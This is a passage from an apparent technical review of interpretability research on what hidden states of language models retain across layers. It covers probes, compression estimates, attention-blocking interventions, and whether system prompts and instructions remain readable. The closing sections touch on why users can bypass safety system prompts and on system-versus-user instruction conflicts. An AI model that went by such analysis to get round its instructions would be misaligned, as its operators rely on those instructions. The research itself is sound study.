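Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a much more abrupt change in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which both have 32 layers. They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of general text, with a separate probe for each layer and each nearby position. For example, one probe was trained to predict the token just before a given position from the layer 5 state at that position.

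On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens declined gradually. At the last token of a name, it collapsed within the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes would soon be unable to identify either "Star" or "Wars" from the state at "Wars". Accuracy also collapsed at the last token of words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern", which Llama-2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At the first and middle tokens of a name, accuracy declined much less. When a name was a single token, the probes could still identify the token before it nearly every time.

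Feucht and colleagues think that a model's early layers replace the tokens that make up a word with the concept the word represents. The token "astern" has little to do with the meaning of "northeastern", so the model needs some way to get from the tokens to the word, and the last token is the first position where all of them are available. Earlier research had also found that facts about a name collect at its last token.

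They then tried the reverse, searching text for sequences that show the drop. With Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences they found were names or words made of several tokens, but the search missed more than 98% of such words. With Llama-3-8b, only 5% were. That model's vocabulary is four times as large, so it splits fewer words into several tokens, and the sequences found with it included stock phrases such as "gold medalists". The drop is clear on average, but it doesn't reliably identify what a model treats as a unit.

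Calling this "erasure" overstates what the probes measured, because they may have missed information that the models kept. Each probe learned a single set of weights from all kinds of tokens, so it will miss "Star" if a model stores it along a different direction at the end of a name. Feucht and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation, that their probes had seen too few names, because the probes would then have done worse on first and middle tokens too. A probe trained only on the last tokens of names would better test whether the information is gone. It was probably still there in some form, since SipIt recovered every test prompt from the states of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of these models.

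### Words and relations in newer models

More recent probing studies, which cover many more models, mostly find that individual words become harder to identify after the first layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared how 25 models represent a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense. In English, linear probes identified the dictionary form with 80–100% accuracy in the early layers and did steadily worse in later layers, though large decoder-only models kept more of this information than the others. Accuracy for inflection stayed at about 90% or higher throughout. In Turkish, which builds long words from many endings, accuracy for the dictionary form fell from 95% to 25%.

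Some of this contrast arises because there are thousands of dictionary forms and only a few inflections, and rare words caused many of the errors. Li and Subramani also trained probes to predict a random label assigned to each word form, and these did about as well as the probes for dictionary forms. This suggests that the dictionary-form probes recognized "walk" and "walked" separately, without relying on anything they share. This matters much less for persistence than for claims about meaning, since a probe can learn a random label only if the state still identifies the word.

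In the same study, probes on the output of attention alone identified a word's dictionary form 20–40% of the time in the middle layers, compared with 60–90% for probes on the residual stream. The word seems to persist mainly because the residual stream carries it forward, rather than because attention retrieves it again.

In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, a few directions accounted for almost all the variation between middle-layer states because some coordinates had become enormous. The largest value in Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The probes remained accurate in the layers that looked most compressed, so variance can collapse into a few directions while the information stays readable.

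The decline isn't always steady either. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes to match each state to the embedding of its own token. Across Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for comparing texts, the match was easy in the first layers, hardest around the middle, somewhat easier further up, then harder again near the end. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 generate text from left to right, so the inequality above applies to them. The partial recovery probably means that later layers put the token into a form the probe can match more easily, though clues from earlier words may also have helped.

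Rizwan and colleagues also compared the models' representations of whole sentences. They took a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that used most of the same words but meant something else, and checked which two were closest together. The third sentence was most often too close in roughly the same middle layers where the probes had the most trouble identifying tokens. So the exact wording still strongly affected the states at a depth where a linear probe could no longer easily identify the words.

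The middle layers may make relations between words more prominent and the words themselves less so. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, tested this with word sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the rule ABBA but no words. They trained a probe to recognize six such rules in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. It did best in the middle layers, where a second probe, trained to identify the latest word, did worse. They report the same general pattern in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models.

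The probes received only what each layer added to the hidden state, so this result doesn't show that the word was lost. A middle layer that added the rule to the state and left the word untouched would produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence from comparing whole states. In the middle layers, the states for "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" became more alike, as measured by CKA. The shared rule therefore accounts for more of the state at that depth, but this doesn't show whether the words can still be read from it.

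### An estimate of compression for whole models

Researchers have also returned to the information plane, this time with models of billions of parameters. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that training a language model amounts to lossy compression, like saving a recording as an MP3. Sorting thousands of coordinates into bins would take far too much memory, so they used a "soft entropy" estimator that works as follows:

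1. Scale every hidden state to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Pick 100 random reference directions. Divide each state among them in shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for the directions closest to it.
3. Average the shares over all the tokens in the sample and compute the entropy of that average. Divide by log 100, the largest value it could have.
4. Repeat step 3 using only the states that belong to one particular input, then do this for every input and average the results.

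The difference between the two entropies is the estimated information about the input. Conklin and colleagues compute the entropies for each layer and average them across layers to get a single figure for each model.

Step 4 is hard to apply directly because the input at a given position is all the preceding text, and most long texts occur only once, which leaves nothing to average. The researchers therefore "backed off" to a shorter label for the input. At the token level, the label is just the current token, so all its occurrences count as the same input whatever came before. They also used labels made of the last two, three and four tokens. For the output, they used the same number of tokens after the current position.

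They applied this to OLMo2, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training, on 10,000 passages of web text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the output rose first. Then, as next-token prediction improved more slowly, information about the input began to fall and kept falling for most of training. Tishby and Zaslavsky's theory predicts these two phases. The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase, but its information about the input then fluctuated without falling much.

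Size doesn't fully explain the difference. In the older Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia had too little training text. The Pythia models were trained on about 7% as much text as the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2.

Other measurements only partly agree with the soft-entropy estimate. Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and found that the dictionary forms of words became harder to read as training went on, which fits a compression phase. But they found the same in Pythia-6.9B, where the soft-entropy estimate shows no compression.

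Conklin and colleagues took pairs of responses to the same prompt and estimated how much information a model's states contain about which one raters preferred. Across 47 models, this measure had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on six standard benchmarks. That correlation is the paper's most quoted number, but it does not concern how much of the input a model discards. The scores had a weaker correlation, 0.52, with how close a model came to ideal compression, defined as the ratio of output information to input information. On the benchmark that tests precise instruction-following, the correlation was 0.39 for the preference measure and only 0.07 for closeness to ideal compression.

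Conklin and colleagues note that the preference data also favour correct and relevant answers. A capable model may separate the two responses by correctness alone, so the correlation doesn't show that preference information makes a model better.

The figures are averages over layers, so they don't show how one layer differs from another. A fall could come from the bottom of the network, the top or all layers at once. The two phases come from comparing the same model at different times, the results on size from comparing different models during training, and the correlations from comparing finished models.

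We can also learn little from the estimates about text from much earlier. Most of the information that Conklin and colleagues could measure concerned the current token and the three before it. Any information a state held about the rest of the 512-token passage, such as an instruction 300 tokens back, went into an unexplained remainder.

### How compressed states can still be distinct

The soft-entropy results seem to contradict the injectivity theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, because states that determine the prompt should not be able to lose information about it.

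The two results can both be true because they use different standards for when two states count as the same. In the theorem, any difference makes two states distinct. The estimator divides each state into shares, which blurs small differences, and then averages the shares over many states, which blurs larger ones.

The answers can differ widely, as in this example with only two reference directions and two equally common tokens, "cat" and "dog". Each cell below gives a state's shares for the two directions.

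| Case | States for "cat" | States for "dog" | Estimated bits about the token | Actual bits about the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well separated | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Moved close together | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Dependent on earlier text | 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.03 | 1 |

The second case is like the binned estimates for the tanh network. The states still differ, but the averages for the two tokens are now nearly the same. A map can move many inputs close together while keeping them all distinct. The theorem then still holds, but the estimate falls almost to zero.

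In the third case, which is more relevant to a report of compression, the state for "cat" depends on which of two texts came before it. Averaged over both texts, its shares are again 0.6 and 0.4, so the estimate is as low as in the second case. But the four possible states are all different, so each one identifies both the token and the earlier text. The state now carries 2 bits in total, twice as many as at the start, even though the token-level estimate has dropped by about 95%.

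Something like this may happen in real models. Conklin and colleagues found that models with better benchmark scores had proportionally less information about the current token and more about the tokens just before it. The token-level curve could therefore fall partly because states are taking in more of the earlier text. But the curves for three and four tokens also fell, so this can't be the whole explanation.

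The estimator also misses a great deal because it uses only a hidden state's dot products with a set of reference directions. A hidden state in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 has 5,120 coordinates, so with 100 reference directions, it can move in at least 5,020 independent directions without changing any of those dot products. Random reference directions still detect large differences quite well, but they would barely detect one bit about the reply language stored along a single direction.

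In exact arithmetic, different inputs almost never produce the same hidden state. The comparison with an MP3 is therefore only partly accurate, because different recordings can produce the same MP3 file, and the original then can't be identified from the file. The soft-entropy results show that, over training, states for different tokens overlap more when described coarsely. A decoder may then need more precision or more training examples to separate them, and rounding is more likely to erase the differences between them.

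### Details that the answer does not need

Fedzechkina and colleagues used probes to read details of an image from a model while it answered a yes-or-no question about the image. Their experiment also tests the bottleneck theory's prediction that a good network discards information its output doesn't need. The images included 2,400 computer-drawn scenes of three to ten simple objects, and the models were Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B.

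Linear probes on the best hidden layer identified the object's shape with 100% balanced accuracy, its colour with 78–85% and its material with 78–84%. Balanced accuracy gives every possible value equal weight. Fedzechkina and colleagues call such results near-ceiling, which describes shape better than colour or material. Results for the background objects varied more. The probes estimated the number of these objects with an average error of 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 2.0 for guessing. They scored 77–87% on two kinds of background property and only 56–67% on two others, where guessing gives 50%.

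Fedzechkina and colleagues then gave the probes far fewer numbers. One set was the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no", two numbers per layer. The other sets contained the model's highest final next-token scores. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| What the probe reads | Object's colour | Object's shape | Object's size | Average error in counting background objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
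| Nothing (guessing) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 100% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, "yes" and "no" at every layer | 62% | 93% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final scores, top 2 | 14% | 37% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Final scores, two for each layer of the model | 85% | 98% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Final scores, fifteen for each layer of the model | 85% | 100% | 87% | 0.84 |

The scores for "yes" and "no" contain almost no information about the object, but the scores for the words the model was not going to say contain a lot. Using about 70 of those scores, the probe did as well on colour as it had with the best hidden layer.

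Fedzechkina and colleagues tested properties named in the question separately from unnamed ones, because a probe could pick up a sphere's colour from a question about a "blue sphere". Named properties were easier to read, but probes also read unnamed ones with high accuracy, using about half as many final scores as the model has layers. Results were similar for photographs. When the question was about some other object, probes detected whether a person was in the picture with 93–94% accuracy from the best hidden layer and 90–92% accuracy from several hundred final scores.

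The tuned lens results depended on the type of probe. On the photographs, a linear probe detected people 69–75% of the time from the "yes" and "no" scores at every layer. A small convolutional network, which can pick up patterns across neighbouring layers, detected them 90–93% of the time from the same scores.

The best hidden layer was consistently an intermediate one. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that the last layer was typically about as good, but their layer-by-layer comparison covers only the properties of the object in question and the amount of noise they added to the image, not the background objects.

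The final scores fill that gap, since any information a probe reads from them must also be in the final state at the answer position. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the final state therefore held the object's colour in a form at least as readable as in the best layer. It also held enough information about the background to count the objects with an average error of 0.84.

Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest two reasons a model would keep such details. Skip connections work against compression, and there is no way to know in advance what a user will ask a general-purpose model next. The second reason makes sense for most of the network, because attention at later tokens can retrieve information from earlier ones. But it doesn't explain the background details in the top row, which no attention head reads. Those details are probably left over because training put little pressure on the model to remove them.

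### Training that makes a detail harder to read

Further training can make such details much harder to read. In *From Recovery to Drop-off*, Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026) compared Molmo2-ER, a model for images and text, with MolmoAct2-LIBERO, the same model after additional training to control a robot. At each of the 36 layers, they trained a probe on the states at the image positions to map the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. They scored each probe by the share of pixels for which its estimate came within about 25% of a reference value.

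| Layers | Original model | After robot training |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.705 | 0.617 |
| 9–27 | 0.701 | 0.606 |
| 28–35 | 0.744 | 0.578 |
| Layer 35 only | 0.752 | 0.506 |

The robot model did worse at every layer, and the gap was largest at the end. Over the last eight layers, the original model's score rose by 0.040, while the robot model's fell by 0.123. The final layer was the worst layer after the robot training, so choosing it because it worked well in the original model would have been a mistake.

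To find which parts of the network caused the late drop, Hackett and colleagues then removed the MLP outputs from three layers at a time and trained a new probe on the final layer after each removal. Removing the last three MLPs raised the robot model's score from 0.506 to 0.584, recovering more than half of the drop. Removing attention from the same layers raised it by only 0.031, and removing the last three MLPs from the original model made almost no difference.

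The improvement came from removing something, so at least some information about distance must have reached the last few layers, where the MLPs were making it harder to read. Late MLPs can do this more easily than early ones because they can change the direction of the residual stream much more. Early in the network, the stream is 100 to 1,000 times as long as any one MLP's output, but near the end it is only about ten times as long.

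Interference occurs in the robot model and in the original model. Hackett and colleagues summed only the original model's MLP outputs, leaving out the image embeddings and attention outputs. Probes predicted distance better from this partial sum (scores of about 0.80 to 0.84) than from the full stream (0.66 to 0.75) until the last few layers, where the scores converged. The rest of the stream apparently made the distances harder to pick out.

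These results come from one pair of models on one set of robot scenes, and Hackett and colleagues ran each removal only once. They measured what a probe could read, but did not test whether the robot moved better or worse. The part of the system that produces the robot's movements reads from every layer, so it may not need distances to be readable in the top layer.

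## Interventions that test whether later layers still use earlier text

A probe can detect information in a hidden state that later layers don't use. Suppose one coordinate of the state at layer 20 is 1 for French and −1 for German, but all the weights in the layers above multiply that coordinate by zero. A probe can identify the language every time, yet the coordinate has no effect on the reply.

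To test whether a model uses particular information, researchers can delete a layer's output or the direction that a probe reads (ablation). They can also block some positions from attending to others, or replace a hidden state with one recorded from a different prompt (patching).

Each method can disturb more than its target. Suppose an attention head gives three positions weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first position is blocked before the model normalizes the weights, the other two weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25. Setting the 0.6 to zero after normalization leaves the other two unchanged but shrinks the head's output.

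### Decodable but not needed

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared probes with interventions on a task where the right computation is known. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The models chose the correct closing bracket with at least 98% accuracy, even when it was ten or more positions away from its opening bracket.

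Probes could partly recover how deeply the brackets were nested at each position. On harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but deleting the direction it used did not lower the model's accuracy. Blocking one attention link in the second layer, from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link.

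Sharma and colleagues describe depth as decodable but not causally used, which is slightly too strong. In an appendix, they report changing the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, and finding that the depth directions help steer the second layer's attention, although the model can apparently find the right bracket without them. The models are also tiny, and the task favours attention because a single earlier token determines each answer.

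### Stored keys and values

Large language models also read earlier positions through attention, and they can do so in every layer. From the hidden state h at each position s, an attention head computes a key and a value:

k(s) = W_K·h(s)

v(s) = W_V·h(s)

The reading position t has a query, q(t) = W_Q·h(t). The larger the dot product of q(t) and k(s), the more weight the head gives to position s. The key affects how much the head reads from a position, and the value is what it reads.

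New text doesn't change the states at earlier positions, so the model can compute their keys and values once and store them in a key-value cache. An attention head in layer 21 can retrieve a name from 500 tokens back if the layer 20 state at some earlier position still contains it, even if the state at the last token no longer does.

The key-value cache contains no information beyond the hidden states. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that keys and values recomputed from the residual stream match the cached ones bit for bit, and that models generate exactly the same tokens without a cache. A probe's failure at the last position is therefore weak evidence that the model can no longer retrieve the information from earlier positions.

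### Blocking or corrupting the earlier text

In 2024, two groups tested through how many layers models need access to earlier text. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, gave models five example translations between English and French, followed by a new sentence. From a chosen layer upwards, they blocked all attention to the examples and, in some runs, to the written instruction. They labelled the sentences only "Q" and "A" so that the labels would not reveal the task.

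When the block started in the lowest layers, the models scored close to zero. Starting it higher made little difference at first, but the translations improved sharply once the starting point reached the middle layers. Starting the block above a certain layer did almost no harm. That layer was around 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B and between 15 and 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B. In Llama 7B, which has 32 layers, it was around 14 for translation into English and 18 for French.

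Sia and colleagues then also blocked attention to the sentence being translated. GPT-Neo and Llama never matched their normal performance, no matter which layer the block started at. Later positions can store the target language after reading it once, because it is a small piece of information. But each new word of the translation depends on different details of the source sentence, so there is no single layer after which these models stop needing earlier text. The layers below the block could also still read the examples for each new token, so the models may have needed the examples throughout the translation.

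Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, either replaced the states at all positions before the current one with random vectors at a chosen layer, or froze those states so that every higher layer read the same version. In a third test, they removed attention from all layers above the chosen one. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and Yi on language tasks, and Llemma, a model trained for mathematics, on arithmetic. All the models had 32 layers.

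| Task | Frozen states | Random states | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming capitals | Normal accuracy when applied to about the top 50% of layers | Normal accuracy in about the top 30% | Similar to random states |
| Single-digit sums | Normal accuracy in the top 50% | Normal accuracy only in the top 10% | Chance level in every case |
| Questions about a paragraph | Normal from layer 20 in Llama 2, 25 in Yi and 30 in Mistral | Only Llama 2 fully recovers, from layers 25–27 | Only Llama 2 fully recovers, from layer 27 |
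| Summarizing news | Normal in the upper layers for Llama 2 and Yi, slightly worse for Mistral | Normal only for Yi | Similar to random states |

Frozen states still contain information about the earlier text, so normal accuracy with them shows only that the earlier positions need no further processing. Random states are a better test of whether the upper layers need to read the text again, and the models performed much worse with them than with frozen states.

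In another test, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked models for the capital of Italy but replaced the states for "Italy" with those for "France". The models answered "Paris" when the swap was in the lower layers and "Rome" when it was in the top third.

On sums, removing attention in the top 10% of layers reduced accuracy to chance. This is odd, because random states in those layers did no harm, so the layers apparently didn't need information from earlier positions. But removing attention also removes what a position reads from itself and from the first token, which many heads weight heavily regardless of the text. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found in *All for One* that blocking the first token badly damaged performance, so they always left it readable. Some of the damage on sums may therefore have come from disrupting the network rather than from hiding the numbers.

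### Removing layers

Another way to test whether later layers depend on earlier ones is to skip a layer and see how much the later layers' outputs change. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this change as

‖u(l) − u′(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

where u(l) is what layer l normally adds to the residual stream and u′(l) is what it adds after an earlier layer has been skipped. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' outputs considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though these layers mattered just as much for predicting the next token.

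They also skipped layers only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top. They concluded that the upper half mostly refines the prediction for the current token. The architecture may explain part of this result. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Write Back the Δ* that deep layers can't revise the states below them. In an 80-layer model, layer 70's output at one position can therefore affect later positions only through the ten layers above it, unless it changes which token the model generates.

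The upper layers pass little on to later positions, but they might still use a lot of information from earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing one token's state at one layer with an average state. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network, after which replacing their states had little effect. The pattern was less clear for a question that required two facts, but the upper half of the network again seemed to use the tokens' states very little.

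Harder problems did not move computation to later layers either. Models trained from scratch on mathematics, however, used more layers for later steps, so the pattern in Llama may come from its training rather than from a limit of all transformers.

Zhang and colleagues used the same measure on Qwen3-8B and found that skipping middle layers had the largest effect. This was also true when they skipped a layer only while the model processed the prompt and then let it generate normally, so what the middle layers computed at the prompt's positions still affected the model's computation as it wrote the answer. In Gemma3-12B, they ranked attention heads by how strongly each head seemed to combine information rather than preserve it. Accuracy fell more when they started by removing the heads that ranked highest for combining than when they removed heads at random. It fell least when they started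 with the heads that ranked highest for preserving.

### What upper layers read from earlier positions

When an answer requires an exact name, a model may retrieve it from earlier text mostly in the upper layers. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "Einstein is my friend" and asked for the friend's name. They let the last position attend to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 of the model's 36 layers. No window in the first half worked, but with the best 12-layer windows in the second half, the model recovered nearly every name.

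Blocking access to the name in eight layers at a time gave a matching result, causing few errors when the layers were in the first half of the network and many when they were in the second. The important layers were clustered around layer 20 and near the end. So in this task, the model had not copied everything it needed to the last position by the middle of the network.

The words between the name and the answer usually didn't store the name either. When the last position could read from those words but not from the name, almost all the answers were wrong. But those words still helped the model find the name. When the positions of those words couldn't read the name, the model often gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" instead of "Orwell".

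In an earlier paper by the same team, *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models in which the last third of the layers took their values from a table with one entry per token. The value for "bank" was therefore the same in a text about rivers as in one about money. The queries and keys still came from the residual stream, so context could affect which positions a head attended to, but not the values it read from them.

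This lowered the loss of a 780-million-parameter model from 0.722 to 0.714 bits per byte of text. At 135 million parameters, a model that computed the values from the original token embeddings reached 0.845, compared with 0.854 for the standard design, and adding the ordinary values back made no difference. But when the larger model used the first layer's values in every layer, its loss rose to 0.741, which suggests that the lower layers need context in their values.

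These models were trained to work this way from the start, so the results don't show that ordinary models ignore context in their deep values. The deep layers in these models also still read from earlier positions, so the results don't show that deep layers can work without earlier text. Those layers mainly needed the identities of the tokens at earlier positions, which are often harder to recover with linear probes as depth increases.

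*AttentionRetriever* (2026) finds a similar pattern in long documents, where the attention layers that best pick out the relevant paragraph are mostly in the second half of the network. When one part of a question depends on the answer to another, later layers are better at ranking the paragraphs for the dependent part. This is weaker evidence than an intervention, because a head can attend to a paragraph without affecting the answer.

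### Already copied, or too easy to need it?

The 2024 results might mean that the last position has already collected the relevant context by the middle of the network, or that the tests required too little of the context for its loss to matter. The tests did require some of it, because corrupting or blocking it in the lower layers often reduced performance to chance. But answering a question about Italy's capital requires only the country's name and the fact that the question asks for its capital. A model might copy that much in early layers and still need to use the earlier text in later layers for a harder question.

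Arithmetic with random numbers provides the best evidence of copying, since the answer depends on every number and the model can't guess it from the rest of the prompt. Mamidanna and colleagues studied sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B. They replaced each token's state after the first 15 layers with an average over other problems, which removed any information about the other numbers. They then let the last position read the other tokens in only two layers. Of the problems it had solved before, the model still solved 99.5% of the sums but only 71% of the two-number multiplications.

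In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) ran the same model on two additions and copied hidden states from one run, the donor, into the other to test where the answer was.

| Layer of the swap | Donor's answer after replacing only the last-token state | Donor's answer after replacing all the other states |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | 0% | About 99% |
| 17 to 32 | 100% | About 0% |

Removing attention in layer 18 and above left accuracy at 99.9% or more, while removing it in layer 17 as well reduced accuracy to about zero. So the model depended entirely on the earlier positions and then, within a layer or two, no longer needed them. This is strong evidence of copying, but only for short prompts with a one-token answer. A longer answer might require the model to attend to the numbers again.

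Information can also move to positions between the source and the answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images. Blocking the 32 heads that normally read the image left about 88% of answers intact, because tokens earlier in the question had already read the image and passed the answer on. When the researchers kept one of those tokens and every token after it from reading the image, only 33% of answers stayed intact.

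Generated text may play a similar role. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) describes a method that saves memory by removing the prompt's keys and values from the upper layers. Generated tokens can still attend to one another in those layers, and blocking this as well made the model perform worse. The drop in performance was larger when fewer of the lower layers could attend to the prompt.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by combining Yan's swaps with attention blocking and varying how much of the context is needed for the answer. The prompt could list 50 invented people, each with a random six-digit code, and then ask for one digit, one code or ten codes. For each generated token, the researcher would block attention to the list from a given layer upwards. In a separate run, they would replace the last-token state at that layer with one from a prompt with different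 codes.

If the model has already copied what it needs to the last position, blocking the list will cause no errors and the swap will make the model output the donor's next digit. If the earlier tests were too easy, blocking the upper layers will start to cause errors as the question requires more codes. If blocking causes no errors but the swap doesn't change the answer either, the model is probably reading the codes from tokens between the list and the last position.

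## Whether instructions and system prompts remain readable at later layers

An instruction's wording, the rule it states, and its effect on the answer can each persist without the others. "Answer in French" and "Please reply in French" differ in wording but state the same rule, and either could have the effect of making *Bonjour* more likely. If the user then writes "Ignore that and use English" and the model complies, the French rule has lost its effect, though the hidden states may still contain it. A hidden state might also make *Bonjour* more likely only because the user wrote in French.

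A probe for wording has to distinguish the two versions of the instruction to answer in French. A probe for the rule has to give the same result for both, including a version it wasn't trained on, and distinguish them from "Answer in German". A probe for the effect only has to predict the answer. Researchers have good evidence about effects, but much less about whether the rule itself can be read from the upper layers at the end of the prompt.

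### The rule at the end of the instruction

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear probe could identify the task at the last token of the instruction, before the question begins. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and pairs of tasks with the same questions. In one pair, the model is given an adjective and must produce its comparative under one instruction and its antonym under the other. The researchers generated 200 rewordings of each instruction. The probe identified the task in more than 98% of held-out examples.

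Since the question had not yet appeared, the probe could not have been reading a planned answer to it. It might still have relied on particular words, because most ways of asking for an antonym probably include "antonym" or "opposite".

The researchers also copied states from this position into a run that contained only the question and a filler token. The right answer moved up the model's ranking, so the states held enough of the instruction to affect the answer. Copying states from two layers together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. On the antonym task, most of the best three-layer combinations in the instruction-trained 1-billion-parameter models included one of the last two of the 16 layers. The instruction therefore seems to remain usable near the top of the network, at least at its own position.

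### Forbidden concepts

A prohibition is a useful test because the output should not contain what the instruction names. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave models prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment. Do not mention white bear" in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. For each of 17 concepts, they trained probes at every layer on sentences that evoke the concept and similar ones that don't. They then applied the probes to the states from the prompts, excluding runs where the model named the forbidden concept.

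The table shows the probes' average scores in Llama-3.1-8B, where a score of 1 means full confidence that the concept is present. The first three rows give the layer where the ban raised the score most.

| Where the probe reads | Layer | Concept absent from prompt | Told not to mention it | Told to include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Average over all tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
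| The concept's own tokens | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| The concept's own tokens | 32 (last) | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The forbidden concept stayed readable at its own tokens through the last layer, and in the average over the text through nearly all layers. At the last token, the signal peaked in layers 1 to 4 and then faded.

The result for the concept's own tokens may show only that the word "bear" remains identifiable at its own position. The score there was already 0.80 in row 0, before the first layer. The average over all tokens includes these positions, so the word could explain that result too.

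To check whether the probes were just recognizing the banned word, Ramnauth and Scassellati banned "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" instead of naming the bear. With states averaged over all tokens, this ban still raised the probe's score in the last third of the layers, by 0.47 in Llama, 0.38 in Mistral-7B and 0.42 in Gemma-7B. The probes were therefore recognizing more than the word, but they could have been recognizing the topic. They were not detecting a prohibition, because orders to include the concept produced similar or higher scores in most of these comparisons. A probe for the prohibition would have to distinguish "include" from "do not mention" for a concept it wasn't trained on.

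Ramnauth and Scassellati also argue that the forbidden concept leaks into the meaning of the reply. Replies were slightly more similar to the concept with the ban than without it (0.285 against 0.273), but they were even more similar when the prompt banned something unrelated, such as flowers (0.297). The researchers dropped replies that named the concept when the prompt banned it but kept such replies in the other conditions, which biases both comparisons. It remains unclear whether the forbidden concept affects the rest of the reply.

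### Probes for the system prompt itself

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) is the most direct test of system prompts. Usama and Chang wrote 20 short system prompts in five categories: minimal, persona, safety, format and subject area. One persona prompt was "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." They combined each prompt with 100 questions. In 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe at every layer on the difference between the states with and without the system prompt. The paper doesn't specify which token position the probe reads.

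The probe identified the category at least 85% of the time at every layer, and 97.8% on average, compared with 21% for guessing. Information about the system prompt therefore remains readable at every layer of these models.

However, the trace may not represent the category. The 1,900 samples came from only 19 prompts (the twentieth was empty), and Usama and Chang report no test on prompts left out of training, so the probe could have learned to recognize the 19 texts. The results for the safety category hint at this. That category contains three restrictive prompts and one with the opposite instruction: "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." An accuracy of 97.8% means about 42 errors, so even if every error involved this permissive prompt, the probe classed most of its 100 samples with the restrictive ones.

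Usama and Chang mainly claim that models register safety prompts without acting on them deeply. They compared states with and without each system prompt using CKA, the similarity measure described earlier, and counted the layers where it fell below 0.95. By this standard, persona prompts changed 50% of layers and format prompts changed 45%. Safety prompts changed 7%, about the same as near-empty prompts such as "You are an AI" (5%). Usama and Chang think this helps explain why users can bypass safety instructions.

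CKA is poorly suited to supporting this conclusion. It subtracts the average state across tokens before comparing states, so if a system prompt added the same vector to every token's state, CKA would be exactly 1 however long that vector was. A probe could still read the vector perfectly, and later layers could act on it. The questions were also general, so a safety prompt was unlikely to change the answers much. A fairer test would use requests that the safety prompt tells the model to refuse.

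### Which instruction wins

Other studies put the system prompt in conflict with the user and try to predict which one the model will obey. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) used conflicts such as a system prompt that asks for at least 10 sentences and a user who asks for fewer than 5. Probes on the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B were trained to predict whether the model would obey the system prompt, the user or neither. Their AUROC rose steeply until about layer 10, dipped slightly after its peak, and exceeded 0.89 in every setting.

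That number is less impressive than it looks, because Zeng pooled the three outcomes into one AUROC. Suppose the outcomes made up 80%, 15% and 5% of cases. A decoder that ignored the hidden state and always predicted these same percentages would score 0.875.

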